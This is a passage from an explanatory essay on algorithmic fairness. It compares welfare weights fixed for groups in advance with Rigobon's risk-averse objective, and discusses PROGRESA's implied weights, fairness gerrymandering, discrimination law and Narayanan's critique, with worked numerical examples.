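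With large groups, the upper and lower limits on the ratio of the weights can be close together. In the earlier admissions example, the cut-offs were 0.6 for the advantaged group and 0.4 for the disadvantaged group, so the true ratio of the disadvantaged group's weight to the advantaged group's was 1.5. If an observer sees the planner accept a disadvantaged applicant at 0.41 and refuse an advantaged one at 0.59, the ratio must be at least 0.59/0.41 ≈ 1.44. If the planner also refuses a disadvantaged applicant at 0.39 and accepts an advantaged one at 0.61, the ratio is at most 0.61/0.39 ≈ 1.56.

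The observer has to compare applicants close to the cut-offs. Averaging over all admitted applicants gives a benefit of 0.8 in the advantaged group and 0.7 in the disadvantaged group, a ratio of only 1.14. Kasy and Abebe note that the same difference between average and marginal cases undermines a common test for discrimination, which compares the average results of the people selected from each group.

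The assumed utility function can change the answer completely. Hu and Chen (2018), in *Welfare and Distributional Impacts of Fair Classification*, study a lender that grants loans in order of a score. They show that the implied weight has the form

w = f(score) × k / Δu(income),

where Δu is the utility that a loan brings to someone with that income and f is any increasing function. If a loan brings everyone the same utility, the weight depends on the score alone. If extra money matters less to richer people, the weight has to rise with income to justify lending to them.

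Suppose two applicants have the same score and incomes of $20,000 and $80,000, and a loan would add $10,000 to either income. If utility is the logarithm of income, the poorer applicant gains ln(30/20) = 0.405 and the richer one ln(90/80) = 0.118, so the richer applicant's implied weight is 3.4 times as large. If utility is proportional to income, the same lending decisions imply equal weights.

### Weights behind a parity constraint

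A designer who imposes a parity constraint does not choose any weights, but the constraint may imply some. In some cases, no positive weights could justify the constraint. *Fair Classification and Social Welfare* proves that tightening a constraint can leave both groups worse off, and a classifier that is worse for both groups has a lower weighted total for any positive weights.

The proof concerns *support vector machines*, which learn a boundary between people who receive a positive decision and those who receive a negative one. The constraint limits the association between group membership and distance from the boundary to a tolerance ε, so a smaller ε is stricter. Hu and Chen count every positive decision as a benefit and measure a group's welfare by the share of its members who receive one.

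They tested this on the Adult dataset, a standard set of census records used to predict whether a person earns more than $50,000 a year. The constraint begins to affect the classifier when ε falls below about 0.175. As it tightens further, women generally receive more positive decisions and men fewer, but neither trend is steady. Both groups do better with ε at about 0.045 than at about 0.015.

This can happen because the constraint applies to people's distances from the boundary, not to the number of positive decisions. As ε falls, the boundary sometimes moves without changing anyone's decision, although the classifier fits its training data less well. When the boundary does pass someone, that person may lose a positive decision without anyone else gaining one. After several such changes, both groups can be worse off.

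The theorem proves that such cases exist, and the experiment covers only one dataset and one constraint. Hu and Chen argue that many other parity constraints would behave the same way, but they do not measure how often designers would run into the problem in practice. They also assume that a positive decision always helps, but a loan that the borrower is likely to default on may do harm. Designers can use their method to compute both groups' welfare for every value of ε before choosing one, which takes about as long as training a single model of this kind.

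The result is consistent with the inverse problem, in which any set of decisions has some set of weights that justifies it, because the inverse problem takes the number of positive decisions as given. If a classifier grants 100 loans, the inverse problem covers only who should receive those 100, so it cannot show that a better classifier would have granted 110.

A planner could still prefer the stricter constraint if she objects to the gap between the groups itself, and Hu and Chen accept that people may reasonably do so. Kasy and Abebe work out the weights that go with different measures of inequality, including the gap between groups. For two groups of equal size, a planner who cares only about closing the gap in average outcomes gives a weight of 2 to each member of the group that is behind and −2 to each member of the group that is ahead, so she counts a loss to the better-off group as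 an improvement. If the share of positive decisions fell from 30 to 24 per cent in one group and from 12 to 10 per cent in the other, she would approve because the gap would narrow from 18 points to 14, even though both groups had lost.

### Who chooses the objective

Kasy and Abebe use implied weights to ask who holds power over an algorithm. They distinguish what the decision-maker cares about, which they call merit, from what the people affected care about. For example, an employer may want productive workers, while applicants want income.

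Many fairness criteria compare people of equal merit and so take the employer's aim for granted. Kasy and Abebe give an extreme case in which every applicant is either productive or unproductive, and the employer knows which. If the employer hires all the productive applicants and nobody else, the hiring satisfies *predictive parity*, which requires the people selected from each group to have the same average merit. This is true no matter how unequal the resulting incomes are or what made some applicants unproductive.

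They propose judging the same decisions by how much they benefit the applicants, and asking which weights would make those decisions optimal. Suppose a firm has one vacancy and two applicants. One has another good offer and would gain $2,000 a year from the job, and the other is unemployed and would gain $12,000. The firm hires the applicant with the other offer, who is slightly more productive. If the aim were to raise applicants' incomes, this choice would be optimal only if a dollar to the person hired counted at least six times as much as a dollar to the person refused.

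The firm presumably holds no such view, since it was pursuing profit. Kasy and Abebe interpret the weights as a measure of people's effective social power, because they show whose interests prevail under the chosen objective. They therefore ask who owns the data, who controls the algorithm and who decides what it maximises. The same questions apply to the hospital algorithm that predicted costs instead of illness.

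The weights show whom the decisions favour, but not who chose the objective or how they came to be in a position to choose it, so "power" is a strong word for what the calculation measures. A high weight can also result from ignorance, since a public agency that misjudges who benefits from a service may heavily favour a group that has no influence over the agency. The weights can indicate where to look for power, but finding it requires other evidence, such as who commissioned the algorithm and who could have vetoed it.

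### The values implied by Mexico's PROGRESA

To read weights from a real policy, a researcher must know how much each person would benefit from it, including those it left out. PROGRESA, a Mexican programme that began in 1997, offers an unusual chance to estimate these benefits. It paid poor households an average of 197 pesos a month, about $20 at the time, if they went to the doctor and sent their children to school. For the evaluation, the government randomly chose 320 of 506 villages to start in the summer of 1998, while the other 186 waited until 2000.

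Björkegren, Blumenstock and Knight (2025), in *What Do Policies Value?*, use this experiment to recover the programme's implied weights. By late 1999 the transfers had raised consumption per person by about 16 per cent on average and reduced illness among young children by 0.165 days a month, but had almost no average effect on missed school days. The effects varied considerably between households, and consumption rose much more in indigenous households than in others.

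The programme ranked households by a poverty score. Björkegren and colleagues model the value of paying a household as

weight × (value of the changes in consumption, health and schooling + a fixed value of being paid).

They first predict each household's benefits from its characteristics, then look for the weights, and the values placed on the three outcomes, that best reproduce the ranking of 7,767 households. Almost all the households were due to receive the same amount, so differences in cost do not complicate the comparison.

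To separate weights from benefits, the method needs characteristics that affect how much a household gains but are not themselves reasons to prioritize it. Björkegren and colleagues use the make-up of the household, such as the number of women aged 20 to 34. If two households are alike in income, size and ethnicity but differ in make-up, their ranks help show how much the policy responds to benefits.

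The table gives the main results as logarithms, so zero means that a characteristic makes no difference. The last column comes from a 2023 survey of 429 Mexican residents, who chose between hypothetical households until the researchers could find the point at which respondents were indifferent.

| Characteristic | Place in the 1999 ranking | Implied weight, 1999 | Implied weight, revised 2003 score | Residents' stated weight |
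|---|---|---|---|---|
| Indigenous household | 0.606 | −0.174 | 0.062 | 0.065 |
| Income (log) | −0.237 | −0.190 | −0.072 | −0.071 |
| Each additional member | 0.116 | 0.104 | 0.086 | 0.015 |
| Each year of the head's age | −0.020 | −0.016 | −0.001 | 0.004 |
| Head completed middle school | −1.007 | −0.727 | −0.416 | −0.065 |

Björkegren and colleagues conclude that the programme did not give indigenous households a higher weight, although it ranked them well above otherwise similar households. Indigenous households gained so much more from the programme that a higher weight is not needed to explain their ranking. The estimate of −0.174 corresponds to a weight of 0.84 (95 per cent confidence interval 0.80 to 0.96), compared with 1 for a similar non-indigenous household. Poorer households did receive a higher weight in 1999, and doubling a household's income reduced its weight by about 12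 per cent. A household whose head had completed middle school had about half the weight of one whose head had not.

Equal weights would have favoured indigenous households much more. When Björkegren and colleagues give every household the same weight but keep the values placed on outcomes, the figure for indigenous households in the ranking rises from 0.606 to 1.987. Average consumption would have been only 1.6 per cent higher with equal weights. A planner who cared only about school attendance would have put richer and smaller households first. The ranking therefore depends on which outcomes the planner values as well as on her weights for different households.

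Björkegren and colleagues also find that the policy implies a higher value for consumption than the households themselves placed on it. If it had followed the households' own choices, it would have implied a value for the transfer but no extra value for spending it rather than saving it. In *The hidden values in government policy decisions* (VoxDev, 2026), they suggest the designers may have worried that parents were spending too little on their children.

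Residents and the 1999 policy both favoured poorer households, larger households and those with less educated heads, although the residents' figures for income and household size are too imprecise to rule out their having no preference. They differed on indigenous households, to which residents gave a weight of about 1.07. The sizes of the weights can differ widely, though Björkegren and colleagues describe the two sets of values as broadly similar. Residents gave a household with an educated head about 94 per cent of the weight of one without, while the policy gave it 48 per cent. The survey took place more than twenty years after the policy, so it cannot show what Mexicans wanted in 1999.

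The implied weights also do not show what the designers intended. The designers built the score by classifying households as poor or not according to income, then finding the characteristics that best predicted this classification. They did not have the experiment's results, and may have had quite different beliefs about who would benefit. Björkegren and colleagues warn that the implied weights can differ from the policymakers' own for this reason. They see the estimates as a way to audit a policy, so that officials who dislike its implied values can change it.

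The finding about indigenous households also depends on the scale of utility. The main estimates use the logarithm of consumption, but the weight on indigenous households becomes positive when Björkegren and colleagues measure consumption in pesos. The weight is also slightly positive when they use only the list of eligible households instead of the full ranking. In both cases it is much smaller, relative to the other weights, than the ranking alone would suggest. The evidence that the ranking exaggerates the favouritism is therefore stronger than the evidence that there was no favouritism.

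The implied weight depends on whether benefits are measured in the logarithm of consumption or in pesos. An extra 20 pesos a month is a gain of 0.18 in logarithms for someone who consumes 100 pesos a month and 0.095 for someone who consumes 200, but the two gains are equal in pesos. Switching from logarithms to pesos therefore nearly halves the poorer person's benefit relative to the richer person's, so the same place in the ranking implies almost twice the relative weight on the poorer person.

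## The case against fixing weights in advance, and the replies

A planner who fixes group weights in advance must decide which groups matter, and how much, before she knows how her algorithm will treat them. Critics have objected to parts of this approach, but seldom in response to Rambachan and colleagues' model, so several of the arguments below are reconstructions. Some of the replies also raise problems for Rigobon's alternative.

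### Groups that nobody listed

Rigobon claims two advantages for an objective based on individual losses. The designer needs no group labels, and there is no danger of *fairness gerrymandering*, where an algorithm looks fair for every listed group but treats some part of those groups very badly. He doesn't develop this into an argument against fixed weights, but the argument would be roughly this. A planner can weight only the groups she has listed, and only if she knows who belongs to them. Her welfare function depends on each listed group's average, so it does not change when an algorithm seriously harms some members of a group but benefits others enough to keep the average the same.

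Kearns, Neel and colleagues (2017), in *Preventing Fairness Gerrymandering*, give the example of a population split evenly by race and, independently, by sex. A classifier accepts all the Black men and white women and rejects everyone else. It accepts half of each race and half of each sex, so it passes a parity test for either attribute alone, yet it rejects every Black woman. They found similar, less extreme violations when applying standard methods to real data. *Fairness of Explanations in Artificial Intelligence (AI)* (2026) describes later experiments in which common fairness methods often satisfied constraints on single attributes while substantially violating them for combinations of attributes.

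The same thing can happen with group weights. Suppose acceptance is worth 1 unit to everyone. The table compares Kearns and colleagues' classifier with its mirror image and with an even policy.

| Policy | Black women accepted | Black men accepted | White women accepted | White men accepted | Welfare per head, ψ = 1.5 for all Black applicants | Welfare per head, ψ = 1.5 for Black women only |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
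| Even | 50% | 50% | 50% | 50% | 0.625 | 0.563 |
| Kearns and colleagues' classifier | 0% | 100% | 100% | 0% | 0.625 | 0.500 |
| Mirror image | 100% | 0% | 0% | 100% | 0.625 | 0.625 |

If the planner weights applicants by race alone, she is indifferent between the three policies. The obvious reply is that she can use finer weights, since Rambachan and colleagues' first proposition lets them vary with any observed characteristic. In the last column she gives extra weight to Black women only, and ranks the classifier that excludes them last. But she ranks the classifier that refuses every Black man and every white woman first, ahead of the even policy. Her weights let her favour particular groups, but they don't penalise a policy for concentrating all the harm on one part of the population.

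Finer weights also require a very long list, since eighteen yes-or-no characteristics produce 2¹⁸ = 262,144 combinations. A designer cannot require parity for every conceivable subgroup because, as Kearns and colleagues point out, any imperfect classifier is unfair to the subgroup of people it got wrong. They therefore consider only subgroups defined by reasonably simple rules over the protected attributes. Even checking a classifier against all of these is computationally hard in the worst case, though ordinary learning methods often work in practice.

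One training method is a game between two programs. One searches for the subgroup that the current classifier treats most unequally, and the other revises the classifier in response. On a dataset about communities and crime, with 18 protected attributes, the method roughly equalised false positive rates across a very large class of subgroups and still produced a useful classifier. A planner could borrow the idea, but the weight on each subgroup would then depend on how the classifier was treating it, rather than being fixed in advance.

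No search can solve the problem of very small subgroups. *Statistical and Structural Approaches to Algorithmic Fairness* (2026) notes that a subgroup with only a few members may yield no conclusive evidence of bias, however large the disparity. Suppose a lender refuses half of all applicants, including all four from some subgroup. This would happen by chance 0.5⁴ = 6.25 per cent of the time, so the result is not significant at the usual 5 per cent level. Samples of this kind are not unusual. In one experiment in *Overcoming the Resolution Limit* (2026), the training data had about 20 examples for each audited subgroup, about five of them with a positive outcome. A planner can still give a tiny subgroup a higher weight, but she will have little idea how much its members would benefit.

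Rigobon's claim to avoid gerrymandering also needs qualifying. The objective doesn't use a list of groups, so nobody can exploit gaps in one, but its score doesn't show how losses are distributed across groups. Suppose a person's loss is 0 if accepted and 1 if refused. Kearns and colleagues' classifier gives half the population a loss of 0 and the other half a loss of 1, and so does a classifier that accepts half of each of the four subgroups. Rigobon's objective uses only the losses, so it scores both the same whatever the value of λ. It can limit how badly a model serves any one person, but its score doesn't reveal when everyone the model serves badly is a Black woman or a white man. Anyone who thinks that pattern is itself wrong needs group labels to find it.

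### Weights that take no notice of results

Rigobon's contrast between given weights and risk aversion suggests another objection, although he does not make it. How much extra help a group should get depends on how its members would fare without it, but a weight fixed in advance stays the same regardless. The planner may therefore favour a group that is doing no worse than anyone else.

In the earlier admissions example, the two groups had the same prospects, yet a weight of 1.5 raised the disadvantaged group's average benefit from 0.375 to 0.420 and cut the other group's to 0.320. If the disadvantaged group had started with better prospects, the planner would still have given it the lower cut-off.

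One reply is that these figures measure what people gain from admission, not how well off they are, and Rambachan and colleagues have in mind a group that starts out worse off. If the disadvantaged group starts at 1 and the other group at 3, the policy leaves them at 1.420 and 3.320, which hardly looks like favouritism. But this reply concedes much of the objection. If the planner fixes the weight because one group is worse off today, the weight is only a substitute for data she lacks on how well off people are. She would do better to collect that data and use an objective that responds to it.

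A better reply appeals to past injustice. Two towns could be identical in everyone's present circumstances and prospects, even though one town's training programme refused all applicants from one group until last year. Many people would say that this programme now owes that group something, and that the other town's programme owes nothing comparable. A rule based only on present outcomes has to treat the two towns alike. The utilitarian and Rawlsian objectives, and everything between them, are rules of this kind, so a planner can express the group's claim with a group weight but not by choosing a different λ.

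A debt can be repaid, however, and after that the planner needs another reason to keep the weight. Suppose the exclusion lasted one year and the group lost an average of 0.375 per applicant. A weight of 1.5 returns 0.045 per applicant each year (0.420 − 0.375), so repayment takes a little over eight years if the number of applicants stays constant. The planner therefore has to track results to know when to stop, even though her reason for the weight lies in the past. It also matters whether the programme owes the debt to the group or to the individuals it turned away, because most of those who benefit eight years later will be people it never refused.

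### Who picks the number

Even a planner with a good reason for a higher weight has to choose between 1.2, 1.5 and 4. She can't determine which is right from data or a theorem, so the number will reflect the preferences of whoever chooses it. This objection draws mostly on Narayanan's *What If Algorithmic Fairness Is a Category Error?* (2026), which does not discuss welfare weights at length. He says that how strongly to intervene for fairness is a question of values, which people have to settle through politics.

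One of Narayanan's examples is Amazon's choice of neighbourhoods for free same-day delivery in 2016. The company said it based the choice on cost and efficiency. Journalists found that a Black resident's chance of living in a qualifying neighbourhood was less than half that of a white resident. Narayanan considers the result unjust because it perpetuates past inequality, but he sees no scholarly way to determine how large a gap is acceptable or how much responsibility Amazon has to make up for it. He warns that in practice the most persistent party may get its way, or the decision may fall to the engineers, who have no authority to make it and may choose whatever is technically convenient.

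Narayanan also draws on the political scientist Charles Lindblom, who argued in 1959 that officials cannot rank their values in the abstract. They learn how much of one goal they would give up for another only by choosing between particular policies, and the answer changes from one decision to the next. This is a difficulty for anyone who wants to fix ψ in advance. A planner might endorse a weight of 1.5 in principle, then balk when she learns that it means turning away someone who would gain 0.6 to admit someone who would gain 0.4. Or she might accept such exchanges for a few places but not for hundreds.

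Gans (2025), in *Algorithmic Fairness*, sees an advantage in having to state a number. An organisation that sets group-specific thresholds must justify them and cannot just declare its algorithm fair by design. The public can then dispute the specific thresholds, and the organisation can change them as society's values change. Gans adds that organisations with explicit criteria meet less resistance from the people affected, but cites no study to support this.

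Narayanan agrees that goals should be explicit and understandable to the public. His concern is how people arrive at them, and he suggests deliberating about values while building and comparing models. A public body could do this with weights by looking at a table of cut-offs, admission rates and average benefits, choosing the row it prefers and recording the ψ that goes with it. The weight would then be fixed for future applicants, but it would summarise a choice between policies. This meets Lindblom's point fairly well, if somebody repeats the exercise when circumstances change.

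Surveys can also inform the choice. Narayanan praises a study in which Megan Stevenson and Sandra Mayson examined how dangerous a defendant must be to justify detention before trial. They asked people to choose between being the victim of certain crimes and spending various lengths of time in jail. Respondents considered even short jail stays so harmful that, Stevenson and Mayson conclude, no existing risk assessment can identify defendants dangerous enough to detain. The survey of Mexican residents about PROGRESA applied a similar method to weights on households.

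Such methods make the weights less arbitrary, but they won't necessarily favour a disadvantaged group. The Mexican residents gave indigenous households a weight of only about 1.07. Narayanan notes that redistribution remains broadly unpopular in the United States, and thinks advocates should work on changing public opinion. If a minority needs a higher weight because the majority has treated it badly, that same majority may decide whether it gets one. Rigobon's approach is also somewhat arbitrary, since somebody has to choose λ.

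### What the law allows

Where the law forbids different cut-offs for different races or sexes, a planner with group weights cannot carry out the policy that maximizes her welfare function. This legal objection is also a reconstruction, and its strength depends on the field and the country.

American employment law addresses cut-offs directly. In the 1980s, public employment offices commonly compared job-seekers' aptitude test scores only with those of their own racial group, so the same percentile could stand for different raw scores. The National Academies' *Issues in Equity and Law* describes how the Departments of Labor and Justice reached opposite conclusions on whether this was lawful and fair. Congress ended the practice in 1991. Under Title VII, the employment discrimination law in the U.S. Code (1995), an employer may not adjust the scores of employment-related tests, or "use different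 cutoff scores", because of race, colour, religion, sex or national origin.

That closely matches the optimal rule in Rambachan and colleagues' first proposition. In their hiring example, the planner gives extra weight to the output of Black workers. An American employer who did this with test scores would break the law. It is less clear whether a prediction from a CV counts as an employment-related test, but Title VII also contains a general ban on treating applicants differently because of race. In 2025 the Supreme Court ruled in *Ames v. Ohio Department of Youth Services* that members of majority groups need no stronger evidence than anyone else to bring a Title VII claim. An applicant who is rejected because of a higher cut-off for the advantaged group can therefore sue on the same terms as any other applicant.

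In *Students for Fair Admissions v. Harvard* (2023), the main authority for universities, the Supreme Court held that race-conscious admissions at Harvard and the University of North Carolina were unlawful. A university may still consider what an applicant writes about how race has affected his or her life, but it must treat the applicant as an individual, which rules out a standard weight for everyone of a given race. On the argument from past injustice, the Court accepted that a government may have a compelling interest in remedying specific, identified cases of unlawful discrimination, but it did not extend this to the effects of discrimination in society at large. It also objected that the programmes had no logical end point.

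NCLC's *CFPB Guts Core Equal Credit Opportunity Act Protections* explains that the Equal Credit Opportunity Act generally bans discrimination but allows *special purpose credit programmes* for economically disadvantaged people or special social needs. This exception used to let lenders restrict a programme to borrowers of a particular race or sex, which was about as close as American lending law came to a group weight.

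In April 2026 the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB), which writes the regulation that implements the act, largely closed that route. The law firm Husch Blackwell's summary, *CFPB Finalizes Major Regulation B Overhaul*, explains that for-profit lenders may no longer use race, colour, national origin or sex to define who qualifies. The Bureau had proposed the rule in November 2025, received about 64,500 comments, most of them opposed, and adopted it unchanged. It took effect on 21 July 2026.

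The same rule ended the Bureau's recognition of *disparate impact*, which concerns neutral-seeming practices that disproportionately harm one group without a legitimate business justification. The CFPB's *12 CFR Part 1002* now states that the act does not recognise such liability. According to Venable's *CFPB Makes Significant Changes to Regulation B* (2026), the changes carry out presidential directives. Berry (2026), in *FTC, like CFPB and others, won't enforce disparate impact*, reports that the Federal Trade Commission stopped enforcing such claims in August. Rouzer (2026), in *Trump Administration Sued Over Rollback of Fair Lending Protections*, announces that the National Urban League and a Massachusetts association of community developers filed a challenge to the lending rule on 29 October.

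The limit on special programmes removes a lawful way for lenders to favour a disadvantaged group openly, and the end of disparate-impact enforcement means they have one less reason to check whether a model without group labels produces very unequal results.

European Union law permits somewhat more, at least for sex. The treaties allow countries to give the under-represented sex specific advantages at work. In *Marschall* (1997), the Court of Justice accepted a rule that gave women priority over equally qualified men, as long as reasons specific to an individual man could override it. In *Abrahamsson* (2000), it rejected a Swedish rule for appointing professors that allowed a sufficiently qualified candidate of the under-represented sex to be chosen over a better-qualified rival. Priority in a tie corresponds to a weight only just above 1. A weight of 1.5 would regularly put the candidate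 with the lower score first, much as the Swedish rule did.

Gans argues that the economic approach fits existing discrimination law better than parity constraints do and fares better in court, but he cites no cases. He also says the law focuses mainly on disparate treatment, which means treating people differently because of their group. This point weakens his conclusion, because using different cut-offs by race is a plain example of disparate treatment.

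The planner's defenders can answer that a policy may be just even where it is illegal, and that the law has changed before. They can also point out that she need not attach weights to race or sex. These laws don't prevent a college from giving more weight to applicants from poor families. Income weights would help a disadvantaged racial group only to the extent that its members are poorer, and a planner who chose them as a cover for race would take a legal risk. Rigobon's individual objective has a practical advantage here because it uses no group labels. Where disparate-impact law still applies, though, leaving out the labels doesn't guarantee lawful results.

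### Narayanan's category error

Narayanan's main argument is about more than the choice of weights. Fairness matters because of what happens to people, and that depends on the whole decision-making system, including the officials who read the scores, the procedures for appeal and the institution's purpose. An algorithm's statistical properties are only loosely related to these outcomes, so asking whether the algorithm itself is fair is a category error.

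His evidence includes another Stevenson study, on bail in Kentucky. After the state introduced risk assessments, white defendants benefited more than Black defendants, because judges in mostly white rural counties relaxed their bail decisions more than judges in racially mixed urban areas did. Within any one county, releases increased by a similar amount for both races. The scores were not more biased than the judges had been, so somebody who examined only the scores would have missed the source of the disparity.

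Other cases involve no gap between groups. Journalists tested a tool that assesses job applicants on video and found that digitally adding a bookshelf or a pair of glasses greatly raised an applicant's score. A tool like this could satisfy every parity constraint and still be useless. Narayanan also thinks it demeans people to make their prospects depend on performing for such a tool.

This is a serious objection to parity constraints, but it applies less directly to Rambachan and colleagues, whose welfare function already counts what people gain from a decision. Their model assumes that the planner's rule determines who is admitted, whereas in Kentucky judges decided whom to release. But a planner could estimate how judges in each county respond to the scores, predict the releases under each possible policy, and rank those results by weighted welfare. Narayanan himself recommends more cost–benefit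 analysis of whole decision systems, as long as it considers who bears the burdens.

The same is true of λ if the losses measure what happens to people. If they measure only prediction error, a planner who minimises them is judging the algorithm by its statistics, however risk-averse she is, and Narayanan's criticism applies in full. Rigobon's objective avoids that criticism only where loss represents harm, as he assumes it does. The argument is therefore about what goes into the objective, and it gives little reason to prefer risk aversion to group weights or the reverse.

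Part of Narayanan's case does apply to every objective of this kind. In the Netherlands, an automated system wrongly accused people of welfare fraud, and they had no proper opportunity to appeal. The scandal brought down the government in 2021. Those who believe that everyone accused has a right to appeal would not want a planner to weigh that right against savings for taxpayers, even if she counted false accusations as a large loss, and whatever the values of ψ and λ. Detaining people for crimes they have not yet committed raises the same difficulty, even if the risk scores are equally accurate for every group.

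Narayanan also questions the assumption that the number of places is fixed. He cites work by Juan Carlos Perdomo showing that, under certain conditions, spending money on more places does more good than spending it on better predictions. In the admissions example, suppose the programme had room for 60 per cent of applicants instead of 50. With equal weights, the cut-off would be 0.4 for everyone and both groups would average 0.420. With room for only 50 per cent, a weight of 1.5 raised the disadvantaged group's average to 0.420 but lowered the other group's.

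## Deriving the weighting from the risk of being anyone

Rigobon's planner imagines becoming one of the people in the data, without knowing which, and asks which model she would want. If she dislikes risk, she pays most attention to the people a model serves worst, because she could be one of them.

### From a lottery over people to an objective

Suppose the data describe n people, and a model causes person i a loss of ℓ_i. Behind the veil the planner has a chance of 1/n of being each person, so choosing a model means choosing a lottery over losses. Rigobon assumes that she judges such lotteries with *constant absolute risk aversion*. She gives a loss of ℓ a badness of exp(λℓ), where exp is the exponential function and λ is a positive number, and she tries to make the expected badness as small as possible:

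(1/n) Σ exp(λℓ_i).

With λ = 5, for example, a loss of 0.5 is about 4.5 times as bad as a loss of 0.2.

To get back to the original scale, we can ask what loss c, suffered for certain, she would find exactly as bad as the lottery. This requires exp(λc) to equal the expected badness. Taking logarithms and dividing by λ gives

c = (1/λ) log((1/n) Σ exp(λℓ_i)).

This is Rigobon's objective, and the planner chooses the model with the lowest c. Suppose half the population has a loss of 0.2 and the other half 0.5. The average is 0.35, but with λ = 5 the certain loss c is 0.402. She would therefore accept an average loss up to about 0.05 higher if everyone had the same loss.

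"Constant absolute" means that her aversion to the spread depends only on differences between losses. If everybody's loss rises by 0.1, c rises by exactly 0.1, and her ranking of models stays the same. *Risk-Averse Welfare Maximization via Marginal Treatment Effects* (2026), which studies a risk-averse planner assigning treatments, calls this property translation invariance and describes it as useful because welfare comparisons then do not depend on the baseline.

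A drawback of this property is that the planner is as averse to a spread between 2.2 and 2.5 as to one between 0.2 and 0.5, although the higher value exceeds the lower by 14 per cent in the first pair and 150 per cent in the second. Someone who cares about proportions would use *relative* risk aversion, as in the earlier square-root example of two people behind the veil. *Fairness Behind a Veil of Ignorance*, which Rigobon considers the closest earlier work, describes the link between risk and equality in those terms.

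### The utilitarian and Rawlsian limits

When λ is small, exp(λℓ) is close to 1 + λℓ + λ²ℓ²/2. Putting this into the objective gives

c ≈ average loss + (λ/2) × variance of the losses,

where the variance is the average squared distance from the mean. In the example each half of the population is 0.15 from the mean, so the variance is 0.0225. With λ = 1 the formula gives 0.361, which is correct to three decimal places. As λ falls towards zero the second term disappears, leaving the utilitarian objective.

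For the other limit, let M be the largest loss. The sum of the n exponentials is at least exp(λM), because it contains that term, and at most n·exp(λM), because no term is larger. It follows that

M − (log n)/λ ≤ c ≤ M.

As λ grows the gap closes and c approaches M, the loss of the worst-served person.

The planner can be very risk-averse and still be far from this limit. Suppose one person in a thousand has a loss of 1 and everyone else has none. With λ = 10, c is only 0.31, because she would probably be one of the other 999. With λ = 100, it is 0.93. So in a large population, an objective that protects half the people when they are badly served may do little for a single person who is.

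So far the model has been fixed. Rigobon's Theorem 3.3 describes which model the planner will end up with. As λ falls to zero, the models that minimise c converge to one with the lowest possible average loss, and as λ grows they converge to one with the lowest possible maximum loss. The inequality above gives the idea behind the second, Rawlsian limit. Since c is never more than (log n)/λ below a model's maximum loss, the model with the lowest c has a maximum loss at most (log n)/λ above the lowest achievable. With a thousand people and λ = 100, that margin is about 0.07.

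Suppose one model gives two people losses of 1 and 1, and another gives them losses of 1 and 0. A pure Rawlsian planner, who looks only at the largest loss, is indifferent between the two models. A planner with any finite λ avoids this awkward result and prefers the second model, because it lowers one person's loss without raising the other's.

### The weight on each person

Training usually proceeds by small adjustments to the model, each of which changes everyone's loss a little. To see how much a change in one person's loss matters, write S for Σ exp(λℓ_j). The objective is then (1/λ) log(S/n). A small increase in ℓ_i raises S at the rate λ·exp(λℓ_i), and raises log S at that rate divided by S. The factor of 1/λ in front cancels the λ, so c rises at the rate

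w_i = exp(λℓ_i) / Σ exp(λℓ_j).

This is person i's weight. The n weights add up to 1, and each adjustment to the model reduces the weighted sum of losses. Every person has the same weight when λ is zero. Otherwise the ratio of two people's weights is exp(λ × the difference in their losses), so with λ = 10, a person whose loss is 0.1 higher than another's has about 2.7 times the weight.

The table applies the formula to the population in which half have a loss of 0.2 and half have 0.5.

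| λ | Total weight on the worse-off half | Equivalent certain loss, c |
|---|---|---|
| Approaching 0 | 0.50 | 0.350 |
| 1 | 0.57 | 0.361 |
| 5 | 0.82 | 0.402 |
| 10 | 0.95 | 0.436 |
| 50 | 1.00 | 0.486 |
| Limit as λ grows | 1.00 | 0.500 |

With λ = 5, the worse-off half has about 4.5 times the weight of the better-off half. If training narrows the losses to 0.25 and 0.35, the ratio falls to 1.65, and if the losses become equal, so do the weights. If the two halves changed places, the extra weight would move to the half that is now worse off, whereas a weight of ψ = 4.5 fixed in advance would stay with the same people throughout.

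The weights in the table therefore apply only to small changes. Suppose the planner can replace this model with one that gives everybody a loss of 0.4. The better-off half's loss rises by 0.2, the worse-off half's falls by 0.1, and the average rises from 0.35 to 0.40. She makes the change if λ is above about 4.8. At that value she is indifferent, even though the worse-off half starts with 4.2 times the weight of the better-off half and the better-off half's loss rises by only twice as much as the worse-off half's falls. This is because the ratio of the weights falls to 1 as the losses converge.

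Because a weight depends on everyone else's loss, the planner needs to see many people at once. Yıldırım, Demir and Doğan (2025), in *Benefits of Online Tilted Empirical Risk Minimization*, point out that the objective reduces to ordinary training when records arrive one at a time. With only one person in the sum, that person's weight is 1 whatever the loss, so λ has no effect. They restore its effect by changing the objective for streaming data. Small batches cause a milder version of the problem. In experiments with weights on groups, *Unification and Optimization of Robust Supervised Learning* (2026) found that the formula favoured the worst-served group in the batch, which may not be the worst-served group overall.

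### An adversary who chooses the odds

The same objective describes a planner who has no aversion to risk but doesn't trust the odds. Imagine that an adversary decides how likely she is to become each person, choosing probabilities q_i that add up to 1. The adversary wants her expected loss to be high but has to pay for moving away from equal chances. Li, Beirami and colleagues (2021), in *On Tilted Losses in Machine Learning*, give the result, a special case of a known formula in probability theory:

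c = max over q of [Σ q_i·ℓ_i − (1/λ) Σ q_i log(n·q_i)].

The first sum is the expected loss under the adversary's probabilities q_i. The second is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far those probabilities are from equal and is zero when every q_i is 1/n.

Suppose the adversary moves a little probability from person j to person i. The expected loss rises in proportion to ℓ_i − ℓ_j, and the penalty in proportion to (log q_i − log q_j)/λ. At the adversary's best choice the two are equal, so q_i/q_j = exp(λ(ℓ_i − ℓ_j)), which gives the same weights as the previous calculation. Here are three of the adversary's options when the losses are 0.2 and 0.5 and λ = 5.

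| Chance of being in the worse-off half | Expected loss | Charge | Net |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 0.3500 | 0 | 0.3500 |
| 0.82 | 0.4453 | 0.0436 | 0.4017 |
| 1.00 | 0.5000 | 0.1386 | 0.3614 |

The middle row is the adversary's best option, and its net value is the c of 0.402 found earlier. Putting all the probability on the worse-off half gives a higher expected loss, but the penalty more than cancels the gain. The penalty for departing from equal odds shrinks as λ grows. When λ is small, the adversary stays close to equal odds, and when λ is large, the planner should expect to be whoever is worst served.

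Rawls used a similar image for the maximin rule, which selects the option with the best worst case. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, he said that following the rule means choosing as if your enemy were going to assign your place in society. Rawls's enemy can do so without penalty, while λ sets the size of the penalty for Rigobon's enemy.

### How much of Rawls survives

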